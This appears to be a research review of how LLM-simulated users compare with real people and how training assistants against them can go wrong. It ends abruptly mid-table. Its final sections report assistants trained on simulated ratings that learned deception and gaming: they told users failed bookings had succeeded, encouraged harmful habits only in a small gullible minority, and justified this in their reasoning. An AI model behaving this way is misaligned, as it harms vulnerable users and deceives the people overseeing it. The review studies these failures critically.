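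The two studies seem to disagree about whether simulated customers are too easy or too hard on the assistant. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers made the assistant look worse than it was on the hardest tasks. With participants in the United States, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed with the simulator.

The simulator's underestimates on hard tasks and overestimates on easy ones come largely from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and sorted the tasks by the number of successes. The hardest tasks had no successes, and the success rate with people can't be lower than zero, so the simulator can only underestimate it. On the easiest tasks, which had five successes, it can only overestimate. Luck widens both errors. If the assistant completes a task in 30% of simulated conversations,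 there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that it will fail all five runs and the task will be placed in the hardest group. The groups are also unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different group.

This problem is smaller in the average over all 18 tasks. The simulator's average was 50.0%, because the researchers picked three tasks from each of six evenly spaced levels, and reruns with altered prompts gave between 46.7% and 55.6%. With people, the average was 45.2% in the United States and between 43.5% and 46.2% in the other three countries, so the simulator was still too easy by about five points. Speakers of Standard American English averaged 50.6%, about the same as the simulator.

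The failures fit this reading. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, matched for difficulty. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people but 40.0% of those with the simulator, which followed its instructions more exactly.

The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. Zhou and colleagues report success rates over all tasks, which could hide some tasks where simulated customers do worse than people. Such tasks may well exist, because if a simulator misreads a script in the same way every time, the assistant will always fail with it, whereas some people will read the script correctly. Zhou and colleagues' gap of up to 14 points is larger partly because it comes from the most favourable of many simulators. The two studies also used different assistants and tasks.

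### Participants who are acting too

The people in both studies were following a script, with no air purifier to return and no money at stake. A real customer about to lose a refund would probably be angrier and more persistent, and might take longer to accept that the shop's rules forbid it. Simulators could therefore differ from real customers in these ways more than either study found.

Scripts can also make people look less competent than they are. Real customers know what they bought and what they want, while participants have to look it up in the task instructions and may misread them. Such mistakes could explain some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attribute to users. If so, part of the "easy mode" that simulated users create comes from the experiment. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had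 played the role properly. The filter probably raised the success rate with people, but may also have removed some participants who were careless in the way real customers are.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), forty participants used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to shop for things such as a monitor or an outfit for a summer wedding. They had a budget but chose according to their own taste. A language model then repeated each person's tasks using a description of that person's background, personality and shopping habits.

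Overall, the simulated shoppers behaved much like the real people. They sent 2.1 messages per session, compared with 1.9 for the people, and gave similar ratings on most questions. Their decisions on whether to buy matched the people's with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But all the human participants found something to buy, so a program that always bought something would have scored at least as well.

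The simulated shoppers took very different routes from their human counterparts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between their sequences of actions averaged 0.11, and each pair chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Some participants were annoyed, for example because Rufus had mistaken their gender, but the simulated shoppers rarely reported frustration. Sun and colleagues didn't have anyone shop twice, so it is unclear how closely a person would have repeated their own steps.

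### Good averages and individual reactions

The most favourable evidence comes from surveys. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that language-model simulations have predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models reproduced reasonably well how people's preferences changed between experimental conditions, but did not capture how much individuals varied or how extreme some of their purchases were.

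These results are relevant to training because a simulator has to predict how users' responses change when the assistant changes its reply, much as a survey experiment measures how the average response changes when researchers change the text. But survey participants usually respond once, to a text that researchers wrote, while a simulated user responds several times, to an assistant that is learning which replies the simulator rewards.

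Researchers can also use survey data to test whether a detailed description makes a model respond as a particular person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of 1,784 people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes, such as whether a participant would share a news article.

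The twins estimated average answers fairly well, with a mean about as close to the true mean as that of a random sample of ten people. But the correlation between an individual's answers and their twin's averaged only 0.197. It was 0.145 when the model was given only the person's demographic details and 0.080 when it was given no information about them. Accuracy, measured as one minus the average error as a share of the scale, barely changed, from 0.734 with no description to 0.746 with demographics and 0.748 with the full description. Random answers scored 0.629.

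Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew only the person's demographic details than to the person's own.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
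- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were also more accepting of technology, including hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality: twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and to avoid common errors of judgement.

The last two could matter a lot in training, because a simulated user who trusts technology and already knows the facts is less likely to be suspicious of an assistant or confused by it. Adding detail to a persona may even introduce bias. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, reports that more detailed descriptions made simulated opinions more progressive.

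Earlier twin studies reported much better figures. In one, agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how such a score can coexist with a low correlation. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. A model can score well on overall accuracy just by predicting what most people like and dislike.

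In the data from Peng and colleagues, the models' average answers correlated at 0.774 with people's average answers. But across four data sets, the models' predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in how individuals deviated from the average answer. In all four, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the model. People's unpredictability was not the main reason, because 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable when about 2,000 people answered the same questions again roughly four weeks later.

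Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning the twins on human answers raised the spread of their answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made them worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a given question. A simulated population can therefore show a realistic range of answers even when its members don't answer like the individuals they simulate.

Simulated users don't have to copy particular people to be useful for training an assistant, but they do have to react to the right things. A persona prompt relies on the model to work out how the person would react in situations the description doesn't mention, and the twins were weakest in those situations.

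A simulator can match people's overall behaviour perfectly without reacting to the same things. Suppose an assistant makes false claims in 10% of its replies, and people object to all of those replies and no others. A simulator that objects to a random 10% of replies has the same overall rate, so its Dice score is 100. But it is no more likely to object to a reply with a false claim than to one without.

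The simulator error δ in Wang and colleagues' bound does reflect the problem. If we count only whether the user objects, the probabilities of objecting and not objecting each differ between simulated and real users by 0.9 after a false claim and by 0.1 after a true reply. With false claims in 10% of replies, δ is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36. If training then leads the assistant to make false claims in every reply, δ rises to 1.8.

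### Personas that drift

A simulator can also drift out of character during a conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this in conversations of 10 to 60 turns, in which three small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters played patients, students and chat partners. Another language model checked whether each message fitted the persona prompt, whether it contradicted an earlier message, and whether questions about the character would still get the same answers at that point in the conversation.

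When Llama-8B and Gemma-2B each played a patient seeking help with a mental health problem, about a third of each model's messages didn't fit the persona. But Gemma-2B contradicted its own earlier messages in fewer than 2% of cases, so its conversations could seem coherent to someone who hadn't read the prompt.

Abdulhai and colleagues observe that simulated patients tend to switch abruptly from depression to cheerfulness after a few turns. An assistant that trains with such patients can earn a high reward for a few comforting phrases. They also cite earlier work in which a simulated student was easily persuaded, and the teacher model learned to talk it into a learning style that was easier to teach instead of using the one the student preferred.

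To reduce drift, Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-8B with reinforcement learning, using agreement with the persona prompt as the reward. This raised its consistency by 20.6% when playing students, 37.6% when playing patients and 58.5% when playing chat partners, and the improvement persisted in long conversations. Larger models may drift less without this training, but the study did not test them.

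A simulated person can be too consistent to be realistic. Some models already answer surveys more consistently than people do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test–retest reliability of 0.93 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.78 for humans. Real people also change their minds for good reasons, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize this. A simulated patient who stays equally depressed whatever the assistant does would be as useless for training as one who always recovers after two messages, because good and bad support would earn the same reward in both cases.

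## Missing variety and missing disfluency

A simulator could play each user consistently and still play too few kinds of user. Some people send an assistant one curt order after another, while others explain their whole situation first. If the simulator rarely plays curt users, the assistant gets little practice with them.

### Measuring the range of behaviour

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested how well 24 simulators cover the range of real users' behaviour. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, the public logs of chatbot conversations. Each simulator received the goal of each conversation and pursued it with an assistant. The comparison then takes five steps:

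1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, real or simulated. It covers how the user made requests, responded to the assistant, gave background and phrased things, and what each message did, such as greeting, rejecting or asking for alternatives. It has to leave out the topic, so it writes "executing a task" instead of "coding".
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
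3. A clustering algorithm sorts all the descriptions into 500 clusters, each of which stands for one way of behaving.
4. For each cluster *c*, a program calculates *P*(*c*), its share of the real conversations, and *Q*(*c*), its share of the simulated ones.
5. The program then calculates how much *P* and *Q* differ.

The descriptions are essential to the comparison. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users, because both sets of conversations were about the same subjects. The clusters also make sense to people. Fifteen annotators saw three descriptions at a time, two from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

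The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a different value in each direction:

forward KL = sum over *c* of *P*(*c*) × log(*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*))

backward KL = sum over *c* of *Q*(*c*) × log(*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*))

Forward KL gives the most weight to what real users do often, so it is high when the simulator misses common human behaviour. Backward KL gives the most weight to what the simulator does often, so it is high when the simulator invents behaviour that is rare among people. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines the two kinds of error. It compares *P* and *Q* with their average, *M*:

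JS = ½ KL(*P* from *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* from *M*)

With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap at all. Suppose there are only three clusters:

| | Terse orders | Detailed requests | Effusive thanks | Forward KL | Backward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 50% | 45% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Simulator A | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
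| Simulator B | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Simulator A almost never gives terse orders. This adds 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.05) = 1.15 to its forward KL, and its surplus of detailed requests subtracts 0.31. Simulator B produces every kind of user, but half of them are effusive with thanks, which raises its backward KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost the same for both, so a developer needs the forward and backward KL to know what to fix.

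### How far simulators are from real users

As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. These two samples of real users had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.020 for writing and 0.028 for coding. The simulators' divergences were many times higher:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
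| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

A simple classifier using only the descriptions could tell real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. Larger models were not reliably better simulators. Divergence from real users fell steadily with size in only two model families, and the small Llama model came closer to real users than one almost nine times its size.

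UserLM-8B and HumanLM, two small models trained to simulate people, did about as well as the best general-purpose models, but UserLM-8B had an unfair advantage because its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Both did especially well on communication style and the function of each message, where the general-purpose models were weakest.

Most simulators had nearly equal forward and backward KL, so they missed and invented behaviour to a similar extent. In coding conversations, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution, ask for alternatives and point out errors. But it mostly missed the terse, businesslike users who just give orders, and it invented very friendly ones who say hello, goodbye and "thanks, awesome". It did so despite instructions describing users as prone to typos and too lazy to type much.

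Some of this gap may come from the assistants. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whereas the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a newer model, and people behave differently with different assistants. The baseline doesn't include this effect, because both of its samples come from WildChat. The one-line goals also leave out things the real users knew about their situation. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of twenty times the baseline, but a fairer comparison would probably find a smaller gap.

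### Combining simulators

If one simulator misses a behaviour, another might supply it. Mehri and colleagues therefore tried pairs of simulators, choosing one of the two at random for each conversation. For coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together had a divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.246 for the better of the two alone. For writing, pairing UserLM-8B with either of these models gave the lowest divergence, 0.401, compared with 0.411 for UserLM-8B alone.

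Combining simulators can also give a worse result than using the better one alone. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.297 for coding on its own and 0.346 when paired with Claude Haiku 4.5 (lower is better). For a given set of clusters, the divergence of an equal mixture is never higher than the average of the two simulators' divergences, but it is lower than the better simulator's only if the two make sufficiently different errors.

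Most of these simulators make similar errors. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence between them was below 0.10, much smaller than their divergence from real users. UserLM-8B differed most from the rest, which makes it useful to pair with another simulator. But even the best pairs closed only about 9% of the gap to the real-user baseline for coding and 3% for writing. Developers who train an assistant with five different chatbots as users may therefore get much less variety than they expect.

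### Why simulated users are so alike

Researchers suspect that much of the sameness comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. Before this stage, the model has learned to continue text by all sorts of authors, including rude and confused ones. Post-training rewards the replies people prefer, scoring each one separately and giving no credit for variety. If polite, complete answers score slightly higher, training can keep making them more likely until the alternatives almost disappear. This tendency to give a few typical outputs far too often is called mode collapse. It may do little harm in an assistant, but it narrows the range of users the model can simulate.

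The most direct evidence is an experiment by Mehri and colleagues, who compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after post-training. In writing conversations, the model's divergence from real users was 0.557 before post-training and 0.609 after. Forward and backward KL were also lower before post-training. This supports the suspicion, but the difference is only about 9% of the post-trained model's distance from the real-user baseline. A model without post-training is also bad at following instructions, including the instruction to play a user, so its score may understate its variety. Mehri and colleagues tested one pair of models on one task and describe the result as preliminary.

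Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, looked for causes in the training data. They had eight models simulate group chats, in which each participant had a different social role, and compared these chats with recorded human ones. In the simulated chats, consecutive messages were more alike and the tone was more positive. The first topic raised also dominated the rest of the conversation. For example, when someone mentioned a park, everyone kept talking about picnics and relaxing there. Over the first 30 messages, the participants sounded more and more alike.

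Bian and colleagues then examined preference data sets that developers use in post-training, which contain ratings of alternative replies to the same prompt. The preferred replies tended to be more positive and to repeat more of what had already come up. That fits the explanation, although it doesn't show that these data sets caused the behaviour of the eight models.

Post-training can't be the only cause, because some of the distortion is already in the text that models learn from. When Bian and colleagues asked models to invent social roles, between 27% and 62% of the roles were professionals, such as engineers and teachers. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workforce but 52.2% of the mentions of occupations in a large collection of books. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as labourers, make up 40.2% of the workforce but 1.7% of the mentions in books and at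 most 6.4% of the invented roles. So if a developer asks a model to write the persona prompts as well as play them, the prompts will probably leave out many kinds of people.

### Stereotyped groups

Survey research suggests that giving simulated users different ages, incomes and political views produces the wrong kind of variety. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, compared simulated respondents' answers with high-quality polls. The simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, but they also made some answers look nearly universal.

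These findings seem to contradict each other, since exaggerated differences should mean more disagreement. But both would follow if each simulated respondent gave the answer that is most typical of their group. The following table shows an extreme case with two groups of equal size:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Difference | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, people | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 50% |
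| Question 1, simulated | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Question 2, people | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 65% |
| Question 2, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

The groups differ by ten points on both questions. On question 1, the typical answer is different in each group, so the simulation turns a small difference into total disagreement. On question 2, a majority of each group agrees, so the simulation makes everyone agree and the difference disappears. In both cases, the simulation loses the disagreement within each group. Real models are less extreme than this, and Pew's results may have other causes too, but Peng and colleagues' digital twins also showed both stereotyping and too little variation.

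Question 1 also shows why a developer can't rely on the overall result. Exactly half of the simulated respondents agree, the same share as among real people, and their answers are just as spread out. The developer can find the error only by comparing simulated and real respondents within each group.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), an overview of the same research, reports that digital twins were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an earlier study of ChatGPT, found that small changes in the wording of the prompt altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A developer who has checked a simulated population would therefore have to check it again whenever the model or prompt changes.

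None of these surveys involved training an assistant, but an assistant trained on simulated users would plausibly learn their stereotypes. If every simulated 75-year-old is confused by technology, an assistant that explains everything twice to older users will earn a higher reward, and a retired programmer will find it patronizing. Too little variety can also cause simulator collapse, in which an assistant learns to handle one narrow kind of user and fails with others.

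### What people learn from an "um"

Simulated users also lack disfluency, the hesitations, repetitions, self-corrections and fragments of ordinary speech. Listeners get information from these. *Prompts versus Rules* (Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that speakers often say "um" or "uh" when they are planning a complicated sentence or searching for a word. A listener who hears one can expect more and wait for it. An "um" after a yes-or-no question may be a sign of doubt.

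Self-corrections, which linguists call repairs, change the content of what was said. When a caller says "Tuesday, no, sorry, Thursday", the listener has to discard Tuesday but keep the rest of the request. A fragment such as "the other one" makes sense only if both speakers have the same two things in mind, so the listener may notice when they don't.

People also use sounds to manage whose turn it is. The gap between one speaker and the next is typically only 110 to 130 milliseconds, because listeners plan their reply while the other person is still talking. A short "mm-hmm" (a backchannel) shows that the listener is paying attention and doesn't want to take over. An interruption can be an attempt to take over, or a refusal to let the other person take over.

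Typed conversations have similar signals. People make typos, leave sentences unfinished, or send a request and then a correction in a separate message. The replies "ok" and "ok..." can mean different things.

### Asking a model to hesitate

A developer can tell a simulator to hesitate, but Wang and colleagues found that the result often differs from the instruction. They work for Dialpad, a company that makes voice agents, and were comparing prompts with a rule-based method of their own. They took 299 points in recorded phone conversations and had three models write the caller's next reply. The instructions asked for hesitations occasionally, in roughly half of the sentences, or in most sentences. They also tried the prompt from τ-Voice, a benchmark that turns the successor to τ-bench into phone calls. The table gives the number of fillers, such as "um", per 1,000 words:

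| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Occasionally | 19 | 25 | 37 |
| Roughly half of sentences | 33 | 75 | 64 |
| Most sentences | 35 | 74 | 75 |
| τ-Voice prompt | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Without instructions to hesitate, the models practically never produced hesitations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to post-training, though they couldn't test it. The same instruction produced about twice as many fillers in one model as in another. Asking for hesitations in most sentences instead of half of them made little difference in two of the three models.

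The models also put fillers in odd places. In GPT-4o-mini's replies, about two thirds of the fillers were the first word, and the caller then spoke fluently. The share was 53% to 60% for Gemini and lower for GPT-5. The prompts also asked for false starts, but no model broke off a sentence and began again.

The rule-based method adds disfluencies after the model has written the reply. At each gap between words, a program inserts a filler or repeats the start of the next word with a fixed probability, but it leaves phone numbers and email addresses unchanged. Depending on the setting, this produced 28 to 84 fillers per 1,000 words, and only 11% to 16% of them came at the start of a reply. The rules don't produce longer self-corrections.

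This gives developers much better control over the number of hesitations but doesn't make them informative. The program inserts an "um" regardless of whether the caller is unsure, so an assistant that trains with these callers would do best to ignore it. The prompted models could at least hesitate when a question is difficult, although nobody has shown that they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that control is not the same as realism, and they didn't compare either method with human speech.

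The audit found even larger discrepancies in turn-taking. In τ-Voice, a language model decides every two seconds whether the simulated caller should interrupt or make a sound such as "mm-hmm". Over 20 calls, callers interrupted the assistant 219 times, about 11 times per call, and made listening sounds only 13 times. The benchmark's instructions were to make roughly one such sound per four to six sentences of a long speech, but also to answer no when in doubt.

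The rule-based method again gave more control. Its callers interrupted between 0.24 and 0.54 times per assistant turn, depending on the setting, compared with 0.63 in τ-Voice. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often people interrupt in such calls, so they can't say which figure is right. But a caller who interrupts eleven times and hardly ever says "mm-hmm" would be unusual. An assistant trained with such callers might learn to rush through its sentences. Developers may not notice the problem, because three widely used voice benchmarks publish the settings for their simulated callers but not how often the callers interrupted or hesitated.

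### What gives simulated users away

In typed conversations, a lack of slips is one of the easiest ways to recognize a simulated user. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) showed annotators pairs of customer-service conversations, one with a real customer and one with a simulated customer who had the same profile. Across 500 sessions, they asked the annotators to pick out the human and explain why they judged the other to be a machine.

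The annotators recognized general-purpose models more than 98% of the time. They were right 61.8% of the time about a model fine-tuned on real customers' messages, and 49.5% of the time about TRACER, which adds reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning. Guessing would have given 50%. These were the main reasons, as a percentage of conversations:

| Reason | Gemini | Doubao Pro | Fine-tuned only | TRACER |
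|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human imperfections | 96.6 | 98.8 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Too much information at once | 87.2 | 78.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Too cooperative | 81.0 | 85.8 | 30.4 | 27.2 |
| Sentences too neat | 43.4 | 50.6 | 29.6 | 17.0 |
| Out of character | 38.4 | 46.2 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Mechanical replies | 8.0 | 82.4 | 13.8 | 4.4 |

These percentages depend partly on the annotators' instructions. Their guide listed typos and filler words as signs of a human and very complete answers as signs of a machine, and they chose their reasons from a fixed list. The table therefore shows that the simulated users lacked these features, but not that people would have noticed the same ones without the guide.

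The results show that customers' slips are easier to imitate than their behaviour. Fine-tuning reduced complaints about missing imperfections from almost all conversations to 12%, but annotators still found the customer too cooperative in 30% of them. The simulated customers' decisions were even less realistic. In the real conversations, 51% of customers gave the business their contact details, compared with 12% of those played by the fine-tuned model. TRACER's additional training raised the simulated customers' figure to 50.5%. A simulated customer can therefore make convincing typos and still decide quite differently from real customers, and an assistant trained on those decisions would learn the wrong lesson.

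### Understanding disfluent speech

An assistant trained only with fluent users may also misunderstand disfluent ones. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models that take speech as input. They generated audio of 2,300 factual questions and added disfluencies to it. Each score in the table is the accuracy with disfluent speech divided by the accuracy with fluent speech, so a score of 0.76 means the model answered about a quarter fewer questions correctly when the speech was disfluent.

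| Disfluency | Average of 22 models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper + GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Fillers ("the capital of, um, France") | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Repetition ("the ca-ca-capital") | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Correction ("Italy? No, wait, France") | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Restart after irrelevant talk | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The models handled pauses and fillers fairly well, since these leave the words of the question intact. Repetition did more harm, mainly when it occurred inside a word. Repeating whole words reduced the number of correct answers by only about 5%, whereas repeating sounds anywhere in a word reduced it by 35%. Human raters could almost always understand what the speaker meant in these recordings, so the models' difficulties matter for people who stammer or have a condition that affects their speech.

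On restarts, 14 of the 22 models lost more than 70% of their correct answers, and the other eight lost at most 13%. The test puts about half a minute or more of irrelevant talk before "Let's start over" and the real question, so its restarts are harsher than most in conversation.

The last two columns suggest that developers can largely solve the comprehension problem. GPT-4o-audio did well on all five, and a system that transcribed the speech with Whisper and passed the text to GPT-4o did well on all but repetition. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better. But each question had one right answer, so the best strategy was to ignore the disfluency. The benchmark can't show whether a model would notice from an "um" that the speaker was unsure.

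### What an assistant may fail to learn

In principle, an assistant can't learn to use a signal that never occurs in training, or that occurs but predicts nothing. Suppose it has explained something and the user replies "ok". The assistant could check whether the user has understood. Say that checking always lowers a judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 10, by 0.2 points because it takes time, but adds 2 points if the user was confused. Checking then raises the average score if more than 10% of users who say "ok" are confused.

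If 30% of real users are confused at that point, checking raises the average score by 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. Simulated users might say "ok" only when they have understood, and write a clear question about step 3 when they haven't. Even if 2% of those who say "ok" are confused, checking lowers the average score by 0.16 points, and training will remove the check. Similarly, an assistant will learn to check after "um, ok" only if users who hesitate are confused more often than users who don't.

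A more basic problem is that the assistant may have no chance to learn to wait. In the training loop used by Suh and colleagues, the assistant and the simulator take turns sending one message each, so waiting is not among the assistant's possible actions. But a real person may type "cancel my order" and then, ten seconds later, "the second one i mean". Voice simulators allow waiting, but if the simulated callers rarely pause mid-sentence, training will seldom penalize an assistant that starts talking at every pause.

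An assistant also needs practice in repairing misunderstandings, and simulated users rarely give it much. A real customer may say only "no the other one", and the assistant has to work out what went wrong. If simulated customers always restate their request in full, the assistant can just try the task again, and it gets no extra reward for finding the misunderstanding.

All of this is inference from how training works. Mehri and colleagues state that they did not measure effects on the assistant, as do Wang and colleagues. The annotators' reasons in TRACER and the speech benchmark do not concern how a trained assistant behaves towards people. The closest measured result is the trial by Suh and colleagues, in which people preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator. But that simulator differed from the role-play simulators in many ways, so the trial can't show whether disfluency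 contributed to the preference.

An experiment could isolate the effect of disfluency by training two assistants with the same realistic simulator. For one of them, a program would remove the hesitations, slips and self-corrections from the simulator's messages without changing their content. People would then talk to both assistants, and researchers would count how often each one interrupted, missed a sign of confusion or failed to clear up a misunderstanding. A third assistant, trained with the same number of hesitations in random places, would show whether it matters where the hesitations occur.

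## When the simulated person also supplies the reward

A simulated user can both reply to the assistant and score its responses, and the assistant is trained to raise that score. Suh and colleagues used separate judges for the scoring, but other researchers have the simulator do both. This saves computation and resembles asking people to rate a chatbot in an app.

### Errors in reaction and errors in approval

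Let *r* be how much a conversation really helps the person, and let *r*_sim be the reward that training uses. The difference between the assistant's score in simulation and its benefit to people has two parts:

score in simulation − benefit to people = E_sim[*r*_sim − *r*] + (E_sim[*r*] − E_people[*r*])

E_sim is the average over conversations with the simulator, and E_people is the average over conversations with people. The first part is the error in approval, which occurs when the reward doesn't accurately reflect how helpful a conversation was. The second part is the error in reaction, which occurs when simulated users respond differently from real ones and the conversations go differently as a result.

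An error in how simulated people react changes what the assistant practises. If simulated customers never lose patience, the assistant doesn't learn to deal with impatient people, but training still rewards it for helping the customers it meets. Adding some impatient customers would fix this. An error in what simulated people approve of changes the goal of training. If customers give top marks to an assistant that reports a failed booking as a success, training makes such false reports more common, and further training makes the assistant produce them more consistently. More realistic reactions don't fix this. In the bound by Wang and colleagues, even a simulator with a δ of 0 can leave the first part of the gap as large as before.

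A simulator's approval can be a poor reward in two ways. The simulator may approve of replies that people would dislike, as with the generous ratings that Zhou and colleagues found. It may also correctly predict that people will approve of something that is bad for them. Making the simulator more realistic fixes only the first problem.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

An early study of the problem is Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that had already had safety training, in four settings:

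- In therapy conversations, users described a problem such as gambling or violence and wanted to give in to it.
- In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. Training made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The assistant then had new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

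Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of booking. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

In these runs, every simulated user gave feedback that the assistant could exploit, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The assistant received a short description of each user, portraying some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that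 these users were gullible.

Such a small minority is enough because the assistant can treat it differently from everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouraging a harmful habit raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers other users' ratings by 5. Encouraging the habit in everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.84 points, so training would discourage it. But encouraging it only in susceptible users raises the average by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points. As long as the assistant can tell the two groups apart, the highest-scoring policy does this however small the minority is. A developer is unlikely to find a gain of 0.06 points suspicious.

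### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the assistant look safer than it was. The tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Many harmful models scored about the same as the original model, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of the users in training were susceptible.

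The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a list of written principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped reporting false successes but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In therapy and political conversations, training only on borderline cases that the filter had passed still produced plainly harmful replies.

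The assistant's written reasoning was also misleading. When Williams and colleagues let it reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

This study used small models from 2024 and conversations of one or two exchanges, with no real users. Some of its assumptions were also artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. We therefore can't infer from it how often training on real people's ratings would have these effects. However, Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which training on human annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions.

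### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether approval from simulated people carries over to real ones. They instructed two models to stay truthful and trained them to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who commented on two versions of each text and chose one. The models learned to write the version the majority preferred and, in the runs shown below, also to predict the audience's comments.

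GPT-4o then checked the texts for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks):

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
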